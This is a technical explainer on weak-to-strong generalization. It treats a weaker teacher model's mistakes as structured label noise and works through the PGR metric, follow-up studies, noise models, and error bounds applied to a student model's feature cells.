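# Weak-to-strong generalization as learning from structured label noise

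## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable machine learning model trained on a less capable model's answers often ends up better at the task than the model that gave the answers. The name and the standard experiment come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which was motivated by the problem of human oversight of AI. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and then training on the ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Future models may produce work that nobody can check reliably; the paper's example is a million lines of intricate code. No such model existed in 2023, so the experiment used a small model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the future model.

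The small model gets some answers wrong, and the large model trains on those along with the right ones. Researchers have studied training on partly wrong labels, called label noise, for decades, and their questions about careless human annotators also apply when a small model provides the labels.

### The experiment

Both models are pretrained, meaning that they have learned to predict text by training on a very large body of it, but they have not been trained on the task in question. Fine-tuning continues that training briefly on examples of one task. For a yes/no task, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, Burns and colleagues use the following procedure.

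1. Split the examples in half, keeping any that share a question on the same side. Fine-tune the small model on the first half with correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, or teacher.
2. Run the teacher on the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels. On the text tasks they were probabilities ("80% likely to be correct"), not bare verdicts.
3. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, using only the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
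4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do at this task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The split in step 1 keeps the teacher from labeling examples it trained on, so the weak labels contain about as many errors as the teacher would make on new data. Step 4 is only for measurement. Nobody has the correct labels in the situation that the experiment imitates.

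The summary statistic is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 70% on a test set, the student 78% and the ceiling 90%. The student gains 8 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.4. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that scores below its teacher has a negative PGR.

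PGR divides by the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports PGRs of 1537.5% and −1315.4% in two settings for reward models (models that predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer). Such values mostly reflect the small gap, so any PGR should be reported alongside the raw accuracies. An average PGR over many tasks can also hide a few extreme values, which is a good reason to prefer the median, as Burns and colleagues did for their text tasks.

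### What the students recovered

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They first tried naive fine-tuning, which treats the weak labels as if they were correct. The results differed sharply between three kinds of task.

The first was a set of 22 public text classification datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other topics, recast as yes/no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was very weak. PGR rose with both teacher size and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

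On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best first move, PGR was close to zero for the smallest teachers and rose above 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on text it rose. Some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning.

Naive fine-tuning did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to the team's motive, because developers use reward models to turn human preferences into a training signal for chatbots. On OpenAI's ChatGPT data, it usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

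In the text experiments, the large models may have seen much of the material in pretraining and so hardly needed a teacher. A smaller experiment on images addresses this concern. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection. The students were simple classifiers on top of DINO, a family of vision models trained on images without any labels. They reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, which gives PGRs of 58% and 42%. Because DINO was trained without labels, these gains do not depend on the student having seen the answers in pretraining.

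Later work has reproduced both the gains and the weak spots. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B as teacher and Qwen3-4B as student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on preferences between chat replies and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well on coding, with 0.47, but it gave no statistically significant gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The low PGRs for preferences in 2023 were therefore not a hard limit, though nobody has shown a method that works in every setting.

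Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that naive fine-tuning often leaves the student worse than its teachers when the data distribution shifts. Le and colleagues found a milder effect with reward models. In one case, the student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset.

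PGR also counts whatever the student could do before fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested the open model families OLMo2 and Qwen3 on five sets of multiple-choice questions and reported each student's accuracy before fine-tuning, so we can calculate the PGR each student would have had without it.

| Student (teacher) | Teacher | Student, untrained | Student, weak labels | Student, correct labels | PGR untrained | PGR after weak labels |
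|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B (OLMo2-1B) | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| OLMo2-13B (OLMo2-1B) | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B (Qwen3-0.6B) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Most of the gap had closed before training on weak labels began. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure "recovery" from the untrained student instead of the teacher, and on that scale the three students score 48%, 12% and 87%. These figures should not be compared with PGR, which is measured from the teacher. OLMo2-13B has a high PGR of 0.83, even though the weak labels added less than one point of accuracy.

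Still, the OLMo2 models improved when trained on their teacher's answers, even though they were already far better than the teacher and it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

### Why any gain is surprising

Naive fine-tuning adjusts the student to lower a loss, a number that grows as the student's predictions depart from the weak labels. The loss is lowest when the student reproduces every weak label, including the wrong ones, and such a student would score exactly what the teacher scores. Burns and colleagues write that, with unlimited training data, naive fitting should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (September 2026) still calls the finding counterintuitive for the same reason.

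The invented figures from above show what a gain has to consist of. Out of 100 yes/no questions the teacher gets 70 right and 30 wrong. For the student to get 78 right, it must go against the teacher somewhere. Suppose that it rejects 15 of the 30 wrong labels and also, by mistake, 7 of the 70 right ones. It then has 63 + 15 = 78 correct answers. It disagrees with its teacher on 22 questions out of 100, and the loss counts all 22 against it. In general, for a yes/no task,

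student − teacher = (wrong labels rejected) − (right labels rejected),

with each term taken as a share of all inputs. The student gains only if its disagreements fall mainly on the teacher's mistakes. Agreement with the teacher on the inputs where the teacher is wrong goes by the name of imitation, and here it stands at 50%, since the student repeats 15 of the 30 errors.

Burns and colleagues offered an informal explanation. A strong pretrained model already has good internal features for many tasks, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities is wanted. This fits the text results better than the chess results. It explains why a student could do better than its labels, but not why training on the wrong labels fails to make the student reproduce them. Sometimes the student does partly learn the errors. In the same experiments, students with much weaker teachers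 often improved at first and then got worse before completing one pass through the data.

What decides the matter must have something to do with the wrong labels themselves, and label noise has a vocabulary for these.

### Kinds of label noise

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its true label and $\tilde{y}$ its label in the training data. The noise rate is the share of examples for which $\tilde{y}$ differs from $y$. For weak labels, this is the teacher's error rate, so a teacher with 70% accuracy supplies labels with 30% noise. That is within the range of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels that the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports for real-world datasets.

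The usual way to train on such data is empirical risk minimization: among the classifiers $f$ that the model can express, look for the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde{y}_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ might be 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Naive fine-tuning is an approximate form of this, with the weak labels as the $\tilde{y}_i$ and a smoother loss.

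Song and colleagues sort label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. Under symmetric noise with $c$ classes and noise rate $\tau$, every label stays correct with probability $1-\tau$ and otherwise changes to one of the $c-1$ wrong labels, each equally likely. Under class-conditional noise, the probabilities depend on the true class. A photograph of a dog may be more likely to be labeled "cat" than "fish", but the probabilities are the same for every dog photograph. They are given by a transition matrix, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ receives label $j$. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability $p(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i, x)$ also depends on the input $x$, so a blurred photograph of a dog can be much more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

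All three kinds of noise can occur at the same rate, so the accuracy of the labels is not enough to identify the kind. Suppose a labeller gets 200 of 1,000 film reviews wrong, and half of the reviews are favourable. If every review was equally likely to be mislabelled, the noise is symmetric. If the labeller marks 40% of the favourable reviews as unfavourable and makes no other mistakes, the noise is class-conditional. If 200 of the reviews are sarcastic and the labeller takes all of them literally, the noise is instance-dependent, with a 100% chance of error on sarcastic reviews and none on the rest.

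### Why random flips average out

Symmetric noise is the easy case. If a group of favourable reviews are so alike that a classifier treats them all the same way, and each label is flipped with probability 20%, about 80 of every 100 labels will still be "favourable". A classifier that must give the whole group one answer then fits the noisy labels best by giving the true one. In a small group, the wrong label can win the majority by chance. This happens about 6% of the time with 5 reviews, but only about once in 2,700 draws with 25. More data therefore helps, even though the new labels are as unreliable as the old.

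The same thing shows up in the error rates. A classifier with true error rate $R$ disagrees with a noisy yes/no label in two cases: it is right and the label has flipped, or it is wrong and the label has not. With a flip rate $\tau$, its error rate against the noisy labels is therefore

$$\tilde{R} = (1-R)\,\tau + R\,(1-\tau) = \tau + (1-2\tau)R.$$

At 20% noise, the error rate measured on the noisy labels is $0.2 + 0.6R$, where $R$ is the true error rate. A perfect classifier appears to be wrong 20% of the time, and one that is truly wrong 10% of the time appears to be wrong 26% of the time. The classifier with the lowest error on the noisy labels therefore also has the lowest true error. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this property immunity, because the learner can ignore the noise and still find the best classifier. For yes/no labels, it holds at any flip rate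 below 50%. With more classes, the errors are split among several wrong labels, so the true label remains the most common at higher noise rates, up to 75% with four classes.

However, label errors average out only if the learner cannot fit each example separately. Song and colleagues note that large neural networks can memorize a training set with any proportion of wrong labels, and a network that memorizes every flipped label does not average out the errors. Errors cancel only to the extent that the model must give similar outputs for inputs it represents similarly.

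The grouch still labels most favourable reviews correctly, 60 out of 100, but the margin is thinner and would vanish if the grouch marked down more than half of them. Averaging does not help with the literal-minded labeller, who labels all 100 unfavourable sarcastic reviews "favourable". A classifier that can recognize sarcasm and fits its labels will learn to read sarcastic reviews as the opposite of what they mean, and more such data will only make it more confident. If the classifier cannot separate sarcastic reviews from other reviews with similar opinions, it will not learn the mistake as a rule, because the 800 correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

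That last contrast means that the same wrong labels can mislead one student and not another, so we can't predict what a student will do from the teacher alone. Burns and colleagues described their weak labels as instance-dependent noise and considered them much harder to deal with than uniform flips. In a small synthetic test, students recovered from random flips but largely copied errors that were easy for them to reproduce. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) similarly summarize the theory since then as showing that a student inherits the parts of its teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. For a real teacher and a real student, it is difficult to tell which errors the student will inherit.

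## In what sense a weak model's errors are label noise

Many teachers are trained models that always report their most likely answer, so they give the same label to the same film review every time. Because the word "noise" suggests randomness, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) rejects Burns and colleagues' description of their weak labels as noisy.

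### The objection

Let $g(x)$ be the teacher's label and $y(x)$ the true label. Both depend only on the input, with no outside process corrupting the labels, so the chance of a wrong label at $x$ is 1 where $g(x) \neq y(x)$ and 0 everywhere else. According to Lang and colleagues, this rules out class-conditional noise, and even instance-dependent noise is arguably an unsuitable model.

The dispute matters because theorems about noisy labels come with conditions on the noise rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys noise models including Massart noise, under which each input has its own flip rate but all the rates stay below some bound that is itself below 1/2. The true label is therefore the more likely one at every input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows a separate rate for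 each true class and requires the two rates to sum to less than 1 at every input, so that a label still carries information about the truth. A fixed teacher violates both conditions wherever it errs, because it gives the same wrong label every time it is asked, which makes the rate there 1.

Diochnos takes a similar view. The survey notes that labels from a previously trained model can be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the input space. It suggests that noisy teachers often fit better under weak supervision, the study of training on cheap and unreliable labels, than under any single noise model.

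Formally, though, Burns and colleagues used the term "label noise" correctly. Zhu and colleagues define it through the noisy posterior, the probability of each observed label given the input, which can be 0 or 1. In one of their examples, an input belongs to class 2 with probability 1 and receives label 3 with probability 1. Their relative signal strength, a measure of how clearly the noisy labels indicate the right class, is zero at such an input. In his Caltech lecture slides, Abu-Mostafa likewise treats any fixed labelling function as a special case of a random one, with all the probability on a single label for each input.

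For single inputs, however, calling the teacher's errors label noise adds no information. The noise rate is 1 at some inputs and 0 at the others, so it only restates which inputs the teacher gets wrong.

### Noise relative to what the student can distinguish

The two positions are compatible if the noise rate is defined in terms of what the student can distinguish, not the input itself. The derivation below is in neither paper, but it uses old ideas.

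*Deterministic VS stochastic framework*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives the example of telling apples from bananas. Length distinguishes them, but colour alone leaves some doubt. The fruit is the same in both cases, so the uncertainty comes from what we chose to measure. Kearns and Schapire built a theory of learning for such situations in the early 1990s, in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*. In their example of weather prediction, the measured variables do not determine the outcome, so the same readings sometimes precede rain and sometimes do not.

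The same holds for a teacher's mistakes. Let $\phi(x)$ be the student's representation, the features it computes from an input and passes to its final classifier. Suppose for now that these features are fixed and take a limited number of values. Call all the inputs with the same value a cell. The teacher's error rate within cell $z$ is

$$\rho(z) = P\big(g(x) \neq y(x) \mid \phi(x) = z\big),$$

which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even though the teacher is a fixed function.

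This rate behaves like a random flip rate. Suppose that the training inputs are drawn independently at random, that every input in a cell has the same true label, and that the teacher is wrong on 20% of the inputs there. Each training example that falls in the cell then has a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label, independently of the other examples. A labeller who knows every true answer and flips each label in this cell with probability 20% would produce the same distribution of features and labels, so no learner that works only from $\phi(x)$ can tell the two labellers apart, however much data it gets. The randomness comes from which inputs are drawn, so the teacher's labelling can itself be deterministic. This is why Burns and colleagues are right about $\phi(x)$ even though Lang and colleagues are right about the input $x$.

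### Ten cells and a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time

Like the classifier that treats similar reviews alike, a student with fixed cells fits yes/no labels best by giving each cell its majority label. If each cell has a single true label, the student therefore corrects the teacher in cells where $\rho(z) < 1/2$ and copies it in cells where $\rho(z) > 1/2$:

$$\text{teacher error} = \sum_z P(z)\,\rho(z), \qquad \text{student error} = \sum_{z:\,\rho(z) > 1/2} P(z).$$

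In a simple example, 900 inputs fall into ten equally likely cells, 90 to a cell. The teacher mislabels 180 of them (20%). A student trained on correct labels would get everything right, so the strong ceiling is 100%. What the student learns from the weak labels depends on where the 180 mistakes fall.

| Where the 180 wrong labels fall | Student error | Disagreement with weak labels | Teacher's errors copied | PGR |
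|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in every cell | 0% | 20% | none | 1 |
| All 90 in each of two cells | 20% | 0% | all | 0 |
| All 90 in one cell, 10 in each of the other nine | 10% | 10% | half | 0.5 |
| 60 in each of three cells | 30% | 10% | all | −0.5 |

When the errors are spread evenly, every cell has 72 right labels and 18 wrong ones. The majority label is right in every cell, so the student makes no mistakes. It disagrees with 20% of the training labels, all of them the teacher's errors.

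When the errors fill two whole cells, all 90 labels in each cell agree on the wrong answer, so the student fits them without any loss and ends up with the teacher's 20% error.

In the mixed case, the student loses 10 points of accuracy on the completely wrong cell. In each of the other nine cells, 80 labels are right and 10 are wrong, so the student learns the right answer. It avoids half of the teacher's mistakes and keeps all of its right answers, which makes it ten points more accurate than the teacher.

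The last row shows how a student can do worse than its teacher. Three cells each have 60 wrong labels and 30 right ones. The student learns the wrong answer for each of these cells, so it also gets wrong the 30 inputs that the teacher labelled correctly. With ten equal cells, this is the worst outcome, because misleading the student on four cells would take at least 46 wrong labels in each, or 184 in all, and there are only 180. In general, the student's error stays below twice the teacher's, because the teacher must get more than half of a cell wrong to mislead the student on all of it.

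The same teacher accuracy is thus compatible with student accuracies from 70% to 100%. A guarantee that depends only on the teacher's error rate has to allow for the worst of these. This is consistent with a criticism Lang and colleagues make of earlier theory. In an example where a simple rule labels film reviews, they calculate that an existing bound on the student's error over the labelled reviews is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the rule's own error rate. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the bound is 64%, more than three times the error of the labels. We also can't infer the student's accuracy from how often it disagrees with the teacher, since the rate is 10% both for the student that improved and for the one that got worse.

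Abu-Mostafa's slides use "deterministic noise" for the part of a target function that a learner's set of candidate functions cannot capture. Unlike random noise, it depends on the set of candidates and is fixed for any given input. In the slides the target is the truth, but our student's target is the teacher, so the deterministic noise is whatever the student cannot reproduce in the weak labels. This need not be the teacher's mistakes. With 18 errors in every cell, it consists of exactly the 180 wrong labels, but with 60 errors in each of three cells, it consists of 90 correct ones.

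The film-review example also has two students learning from one teacher, a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". One student represents a review only by the words in it. It can copy the rule exactly, mistakes included, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and none on any other word. The other student is a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. It is more accurate than the rule on the reviews the rule labelled. A favourable review of a film about a "horrible" crime presumably has features much like those of other favourable reviews, most of which the rule labels correctly. Lang and colleagues add that training details matter too, since a penalty on large weights might have stopped the first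 student from copying the rule.

The ten-cell example also assumes that all inputs in a cell share the same true label. If they didn't, even correct labels would look noisy to the student, and the strong ceiling would drop below 100%.

### A student that can distinguish every input

A large language model can tell any two different texts apart. If we take this literally, each cell holds a single input, the weak model's error rate in each cell is 0 or 1, and the objection by Lang and colleagues applies to the student's features as well. With unlimited data, the student then imitates the weak model perfectly, as Burns and colleagues expect.

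Real students stay short of this limit partly because they have limited labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this with two linear regressions of the same form. The teacher learns from labelled examples and the student from the teacher's predictions on new inputs. The student could express the teacher exactly and is trained to completion without a regularization penalty. It still beats the teacher, but only with an intermediate number of predictions. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's errors.

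Short training can have a similar effect. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the teacher fits the whole population as well as its size allows, so its errors come only from limited capacity and are entirely systematic. The student starts from zero and stops training before it fully fits the teacher.

For a real student, a cell is best understood as a group of inputs that the student still treats alike after a given amount of data and training. These groups shrink during training. That would explain why students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse, though the pattern alone does not prove it.

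Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones, though on this reading we might expect them to copy more, since they can draw finer distinctions. So copying must depend on the size of the groups and also on whether the groups follow the true answers or the teacher's cues. The student that only counts words is much less capable than SentenceBERT, but it copies the rule better because its features are the ones the rule uses.

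### Teachers that output probabilities

For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used the teacher's most likely move as the label, which makes the teacher a fixed function. For the text tasks and chat comparisons, they used the teacher's probabilities, so the objection needs to be reconsidered in those cases.

Suppose first that we draw each label at random from the teacher's probabilities. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) describes labels of this kind and shows that they cover instance-dependent noise as a special case. If the teacher gives the right answer to a question a probability of 70%, it mislabels that question in 30% of draws. The errors now come from a real random process, so the objection no longer holds. But a student that can distinguish every question gains little from this. Given enough draws, it learns the teacher's most likely answer to each question, so it is as accurate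 as the teacher would be if it always gave its most likely answer.

Training directly on the teacher's probabilities involves no sampling, but with the usual cross-entropy loss it is equivalent to averaging over infinitely many sampled labels. The student's best output within a cell is the teacher's average probability there. More confident labels therefore count for more, and the majority rule no longer holds.

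Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of its verdicts hurts the student when the teacher is confidently wrong, and helps when the teacher is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose that, in a cell of favourable reviews, the teacher gives "favourable" a probability of 0.6 on 70% of them and 0.1 on the other 30%. If we round these to verdicts, 70% of the labels are right, and so is a student trained on them. But the average probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so a student trained on the probabilities answers "unfavourable" for the whole cell. If the teacher instead gives 0.4 on 60% of the reviews and 0.9 on the rest, most of the verdicts are wrong, but the average is 0.60 and a student trained on the probabilities is right.

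### Features that change during fine-tuning

The argument so far applies when the student's features are fixed, as they were in the image experiment with DINO because only the final classifier was trained. Fine-tuning normally changes the whole network, and the weak labels influence how it changes. The comparison with random flips then fails, because it requires groups that do not depend on the labels. A student whose groups change in response to the labels may put inputs on which the teacher makes similar mistakes into one group and copy those mistakes.

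Burns and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning on weak labels changes a model's internal features. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features without altering them, and trained it on correct labels for several text tasks. The probe averaged 72% on the pretrained model's features, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, the same kind of probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. On average, fine-tuning on partly wrong labels made the true answers easier to recover from the features. This does not rule out that the changed features also made the teacher's errors easier to copy.

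For a fine-tuned student, the error rate within a cell is therefore only an approximation, which should work best over short stretches of training in which the features barely change. Over a whole run, we cannot calculate $\rho(z)$ from the pretrained student alone, because training also shapes the groups. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models the training itself, with a larger two-layer network taking many small gradient steps on a weaker network's outputs. The analysis assumes that the larger network has already learned the feature directions that matter for the task during pretraining. So even in a theory where the features change, part of the outcome depends on what the student could distinguish before it trained on weak labels.

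## What the theory of instance-dependent noise guarantees

In the ten-cell example, the student corrects its teacher wherever the teacher gets most of a cell right. We can check whether general theorems about noise that varies with the input lead to the same conclusion. The most useful ones come from Zhu and colleagues, who allow any number of classes and set no limit on the noise rate at any single input, so their theory covers a teacher that always gives the same wrong answer. However, it guarantees no gain over such a teacher unless we apply it to the student's features instead of the raw inputs.

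### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues compare two probability distributions over the $K$ classes at each input $x$. The clean posterior $\eta(x)$ gives the probability that each class is the true label, and the noisy posterior $\tilde\eta(x)$ gives the probability that each class is the observed label. The clean Bayes classifier $f^*$ picks the most probable class under $\eta(x)$, which minimizes the expected error on the true labels. The noisy Bayes classifier $\tilde f^*$ picks the most probable class under $\tilde\eta(x)$, which minimizes the expected error on the noisy labels.

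The relative signal strength, or RSS, at $x$ is

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \min_{j}\ \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)},$$

where 0/0 counts as infinity. For each class $j$, the numerator is how far $j$ trails the most likely noisy label, and the denominator is how far it trails the most likely true class. The minimum picks out the class that the noisy labels do least to rule out.

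In one of the paper's examples, an input certainly belongs to class 2, so $\eta = (0, 1, 0)$, and its noisy labels follow $\tilde\eta = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. Class 1 is 0.3 less likely than class 2 under the noisy distribution and 1 less likely under the true one, which gives a ratio of 0.3. Class 3 gives 0.5, and class 2 gives 0/0, which is ignored. The RSS is the smaller ratio, 0.3. A learner that sees enough of these labels will still choose class 2, but class 2's lead over class 1 is less than a third as large as it would be with correct labels.

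If a wrong class is the most common noisy label, the numerator for that class is zero, so the RSS is also zero, even if the class leads by a narrow margin. Ties aside, the RSS is positive exactly where the two Bayes classifiers agree.

RSS ignores changes that do not affect which class is most likely. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.05, 0.7, 0.25). By Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions, noisy labels with probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) are closer to the truth than labels with probabilities (0.25, 0.7, 0.05), which swap the two less likely classes. But the swapped labels have a slightly higher RSS, 0.69 against 0.67.

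For a yes/no task, let $\eta(x)$ and $\tilde\eta(x)$ stand for the probability of "yes" alone. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - 1/2}{\eta(x) - 1/2},\ 0\right\},$$

which is the noisy margin divided by the clean margin. A review that is certainly favourable and gets the label "favourable" 80% of the time has an RSS of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

### Bounds on the error

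Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$ on the true labels and $\tilde R(f)$ its error rate on the noisy ones. The excess error $R(f) - R(f^*)$ is how much worse $f$ does than the best possible classifier. Consider all the problems in which the RSS exceeds some number $\kappa$ everywhere except on a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that whatever method we use to learn from $n$ noisy examples, at least one of these problems leaves it with an expected excess error of at least

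$$\epsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt{n}},$$

for some positive constant $c$, once $n$ is large enough. More data shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

They then study a learner that ignores the noise and picks, from a set of classifiers $\mathcal{F}$, the one with the fewest errors on the noisy training labels. Its expected excess error is at most

$$\epsilon + \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right).$$

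Here $V$, the Natarajan dimension, measures how flexible $\mathcal{F}$ is, and $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}(\cdot)$ hides constants and logarithms. The two bounds nearly match, so no method that uses only noisy labels can do much better across all problems of this kind.

The proof of the lower bound assigns probability $\epsilon$ to one input whose observed label is always class 1, whatever its true class. The label carries no information about the true class, so any answer is a guess with a 1 in $K$ chance of being right. In the simpler version of the proof, every observed label is a fixed function of the input, as with a fixed teacher.

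The upper bound rests on what Zhu and colleagues call an oracle inequality, which holds for any classifier $f$, however we obtained it:

$$R(f) - R(f^*) \le \inf_{\kappa > 0}\left\{P\big(\mathcal{M}(X) \le \kappa\big) + \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\tilde R(f) - \tilde R(\tilde f^*)\Big)\right\}.$$

To prove the bound, we split the inputs by whether their RSS is above some value $\kappa$. Where it is $\kappa$ or less, we assume $f$ is always wrong, which adds at most the share of such inputs to the excess error and gives the first term. On the other inputs, the excess error on the true labels is at most $1/\kappa$ times the excess error on the noisy ones, which gives the second term. This works for any $\kappa$, so we take the infimum to make the total as small as possible.

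### Applying the bounds to a fixed teacher

Zhu and colleagues do not work out the case of a fixed teacher, but it is simple. Where the teacher is right, the posteriors of the true label and the teacher's label put all their probability on the same class, so the RSS is 1. Where the teacher is wrong, they put it on different classes, so the RSS is 0. For any $\kappa$ below 1, the share of inputs with an RSS of $\kappa$ or less is therefore the teacher's error rate $\alpha$.

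The true labels depend only on the input, so $R(f^*) = 0$. The noisy Bayes classifier is the teacher itself, which makes no errors on its own labels, so $\tilde R(\tilde f^*) = 0$ too. That leaves $\tilde R(f)$, the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. Letting $\kappa$ approach 1 gives

$$R(f) \le \alpha + P\big(f(X) \ne g(X)\big).$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, because whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the student disagrees with it. The right-hand side is at least $\alpha$, so the bound can guarantee at most that the student does no worse than its teacher, and only if the student never disagrees with it.

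In the earlier example of 100 questions, the teacher gets 30 wrong and the student disagrees with it on 22. The bound on the student's errors is 52, but the student makes 22.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, have a sharper inequality for yes/no tasks. For a fixed teacher it becomes

$$R(f) \le \alpha + P\big(f(X) \ne g(X),\ g(X) = y(X)\big),$$

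which counts a disagreement only if the teacher was right. In the example, the student rejects 7 right labels, so the bound falls to 37 errors. The 15 errors that remain between the bound and the truth are the 15 wrong labels that the student rejected. In the proof, Cannings and colleagues drop the term for inputs where the noisy labels favour the wrong class, because disagreement there can only lower the error. That is a reasonable step when we want an upper bound, but the dropped term contains everything a student can gain over its teacher.

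The upper bound for learners that ignore the noise assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the noisy Bayes classifier, which here is the teacher. The student can then express its teacher exactly, so with unlimited data it ends up imitating the teacher perfectly, as Burns and colleagues expected. The theorem therefore does not cover any student that beats its teacher with unlimited data. The oracle inequality still applies when the student cannot express its teacher, but it gets looser as the two disagree more.

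This supports Lang and colleagues, who argued that the noisy-label view misses what happens when one model trains on another's outputs, but it does not rule out the gains. The lower bound shows that for some yes/no problem, a teacher error of $\alpha$ leaves the learner with an error of at least $\alpha/2$. In the problem used to prove this, the mislabelled input is unrelated to any other input, so the other inputs cannot help the learner correct its label. A pretrained student already treats some inputs as similar, which the theorem does not account for.

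### Applying them to the student's cells

The theorems hold for any description of the inputs, so we can replace $x$ by the student's features and let each cell $z$ play the part of a single input. In the ten-cell example, all inputs in a cell share a true label and the teacher mislabels a share $\rho(z)$ of them. The yes/no formula then gives

$$\mathcal{M}(z) = \max\{1 - 2\rho(z),\ 0\}.$$

The table compares the bound from single inputs (teacher error plus disagreement) with the bound from cells. The $\epsilon$ in the theorems is the share of inputs in cells with an RSS of 0.

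| Where the 180 wrong labels fall | Bound from single inputs | RSS of the cells | Share in cells with RSS 0 | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in every cell | 40% | 0.6 in all ten | 0% | 0% |
| All 90 in each of two cells | 20% | 0 in two, 1 in eight | 20% | 20% |
| All 90 in one cell, 10 in each of the other nine | 30% | 0 in one, about 0.78 in nine | 10% | 10% |
| 60 in each of three cells | 30% | 0 in three, 1 in seven | 30% | 30% |

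The condition on $\mathcal{F}$ now holds. The student can give any label to any cell, so $\mathcal{F}$ includes the noisy Bayes classifier for this description, which picks the majority label in each cell. With enough data, the upper bound falls to $\epsilon$, which equals the student's actual error in every row. The theory now predicts that the student corrects all the errors when they are spread evenly and does worse than its teacher when 60 errors fall in each of three cells.

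$R(f^*)$ also now means the lowest error that any classifier can reach with the student's features, so the bound measures how far the student falls short of its strong ceiling.

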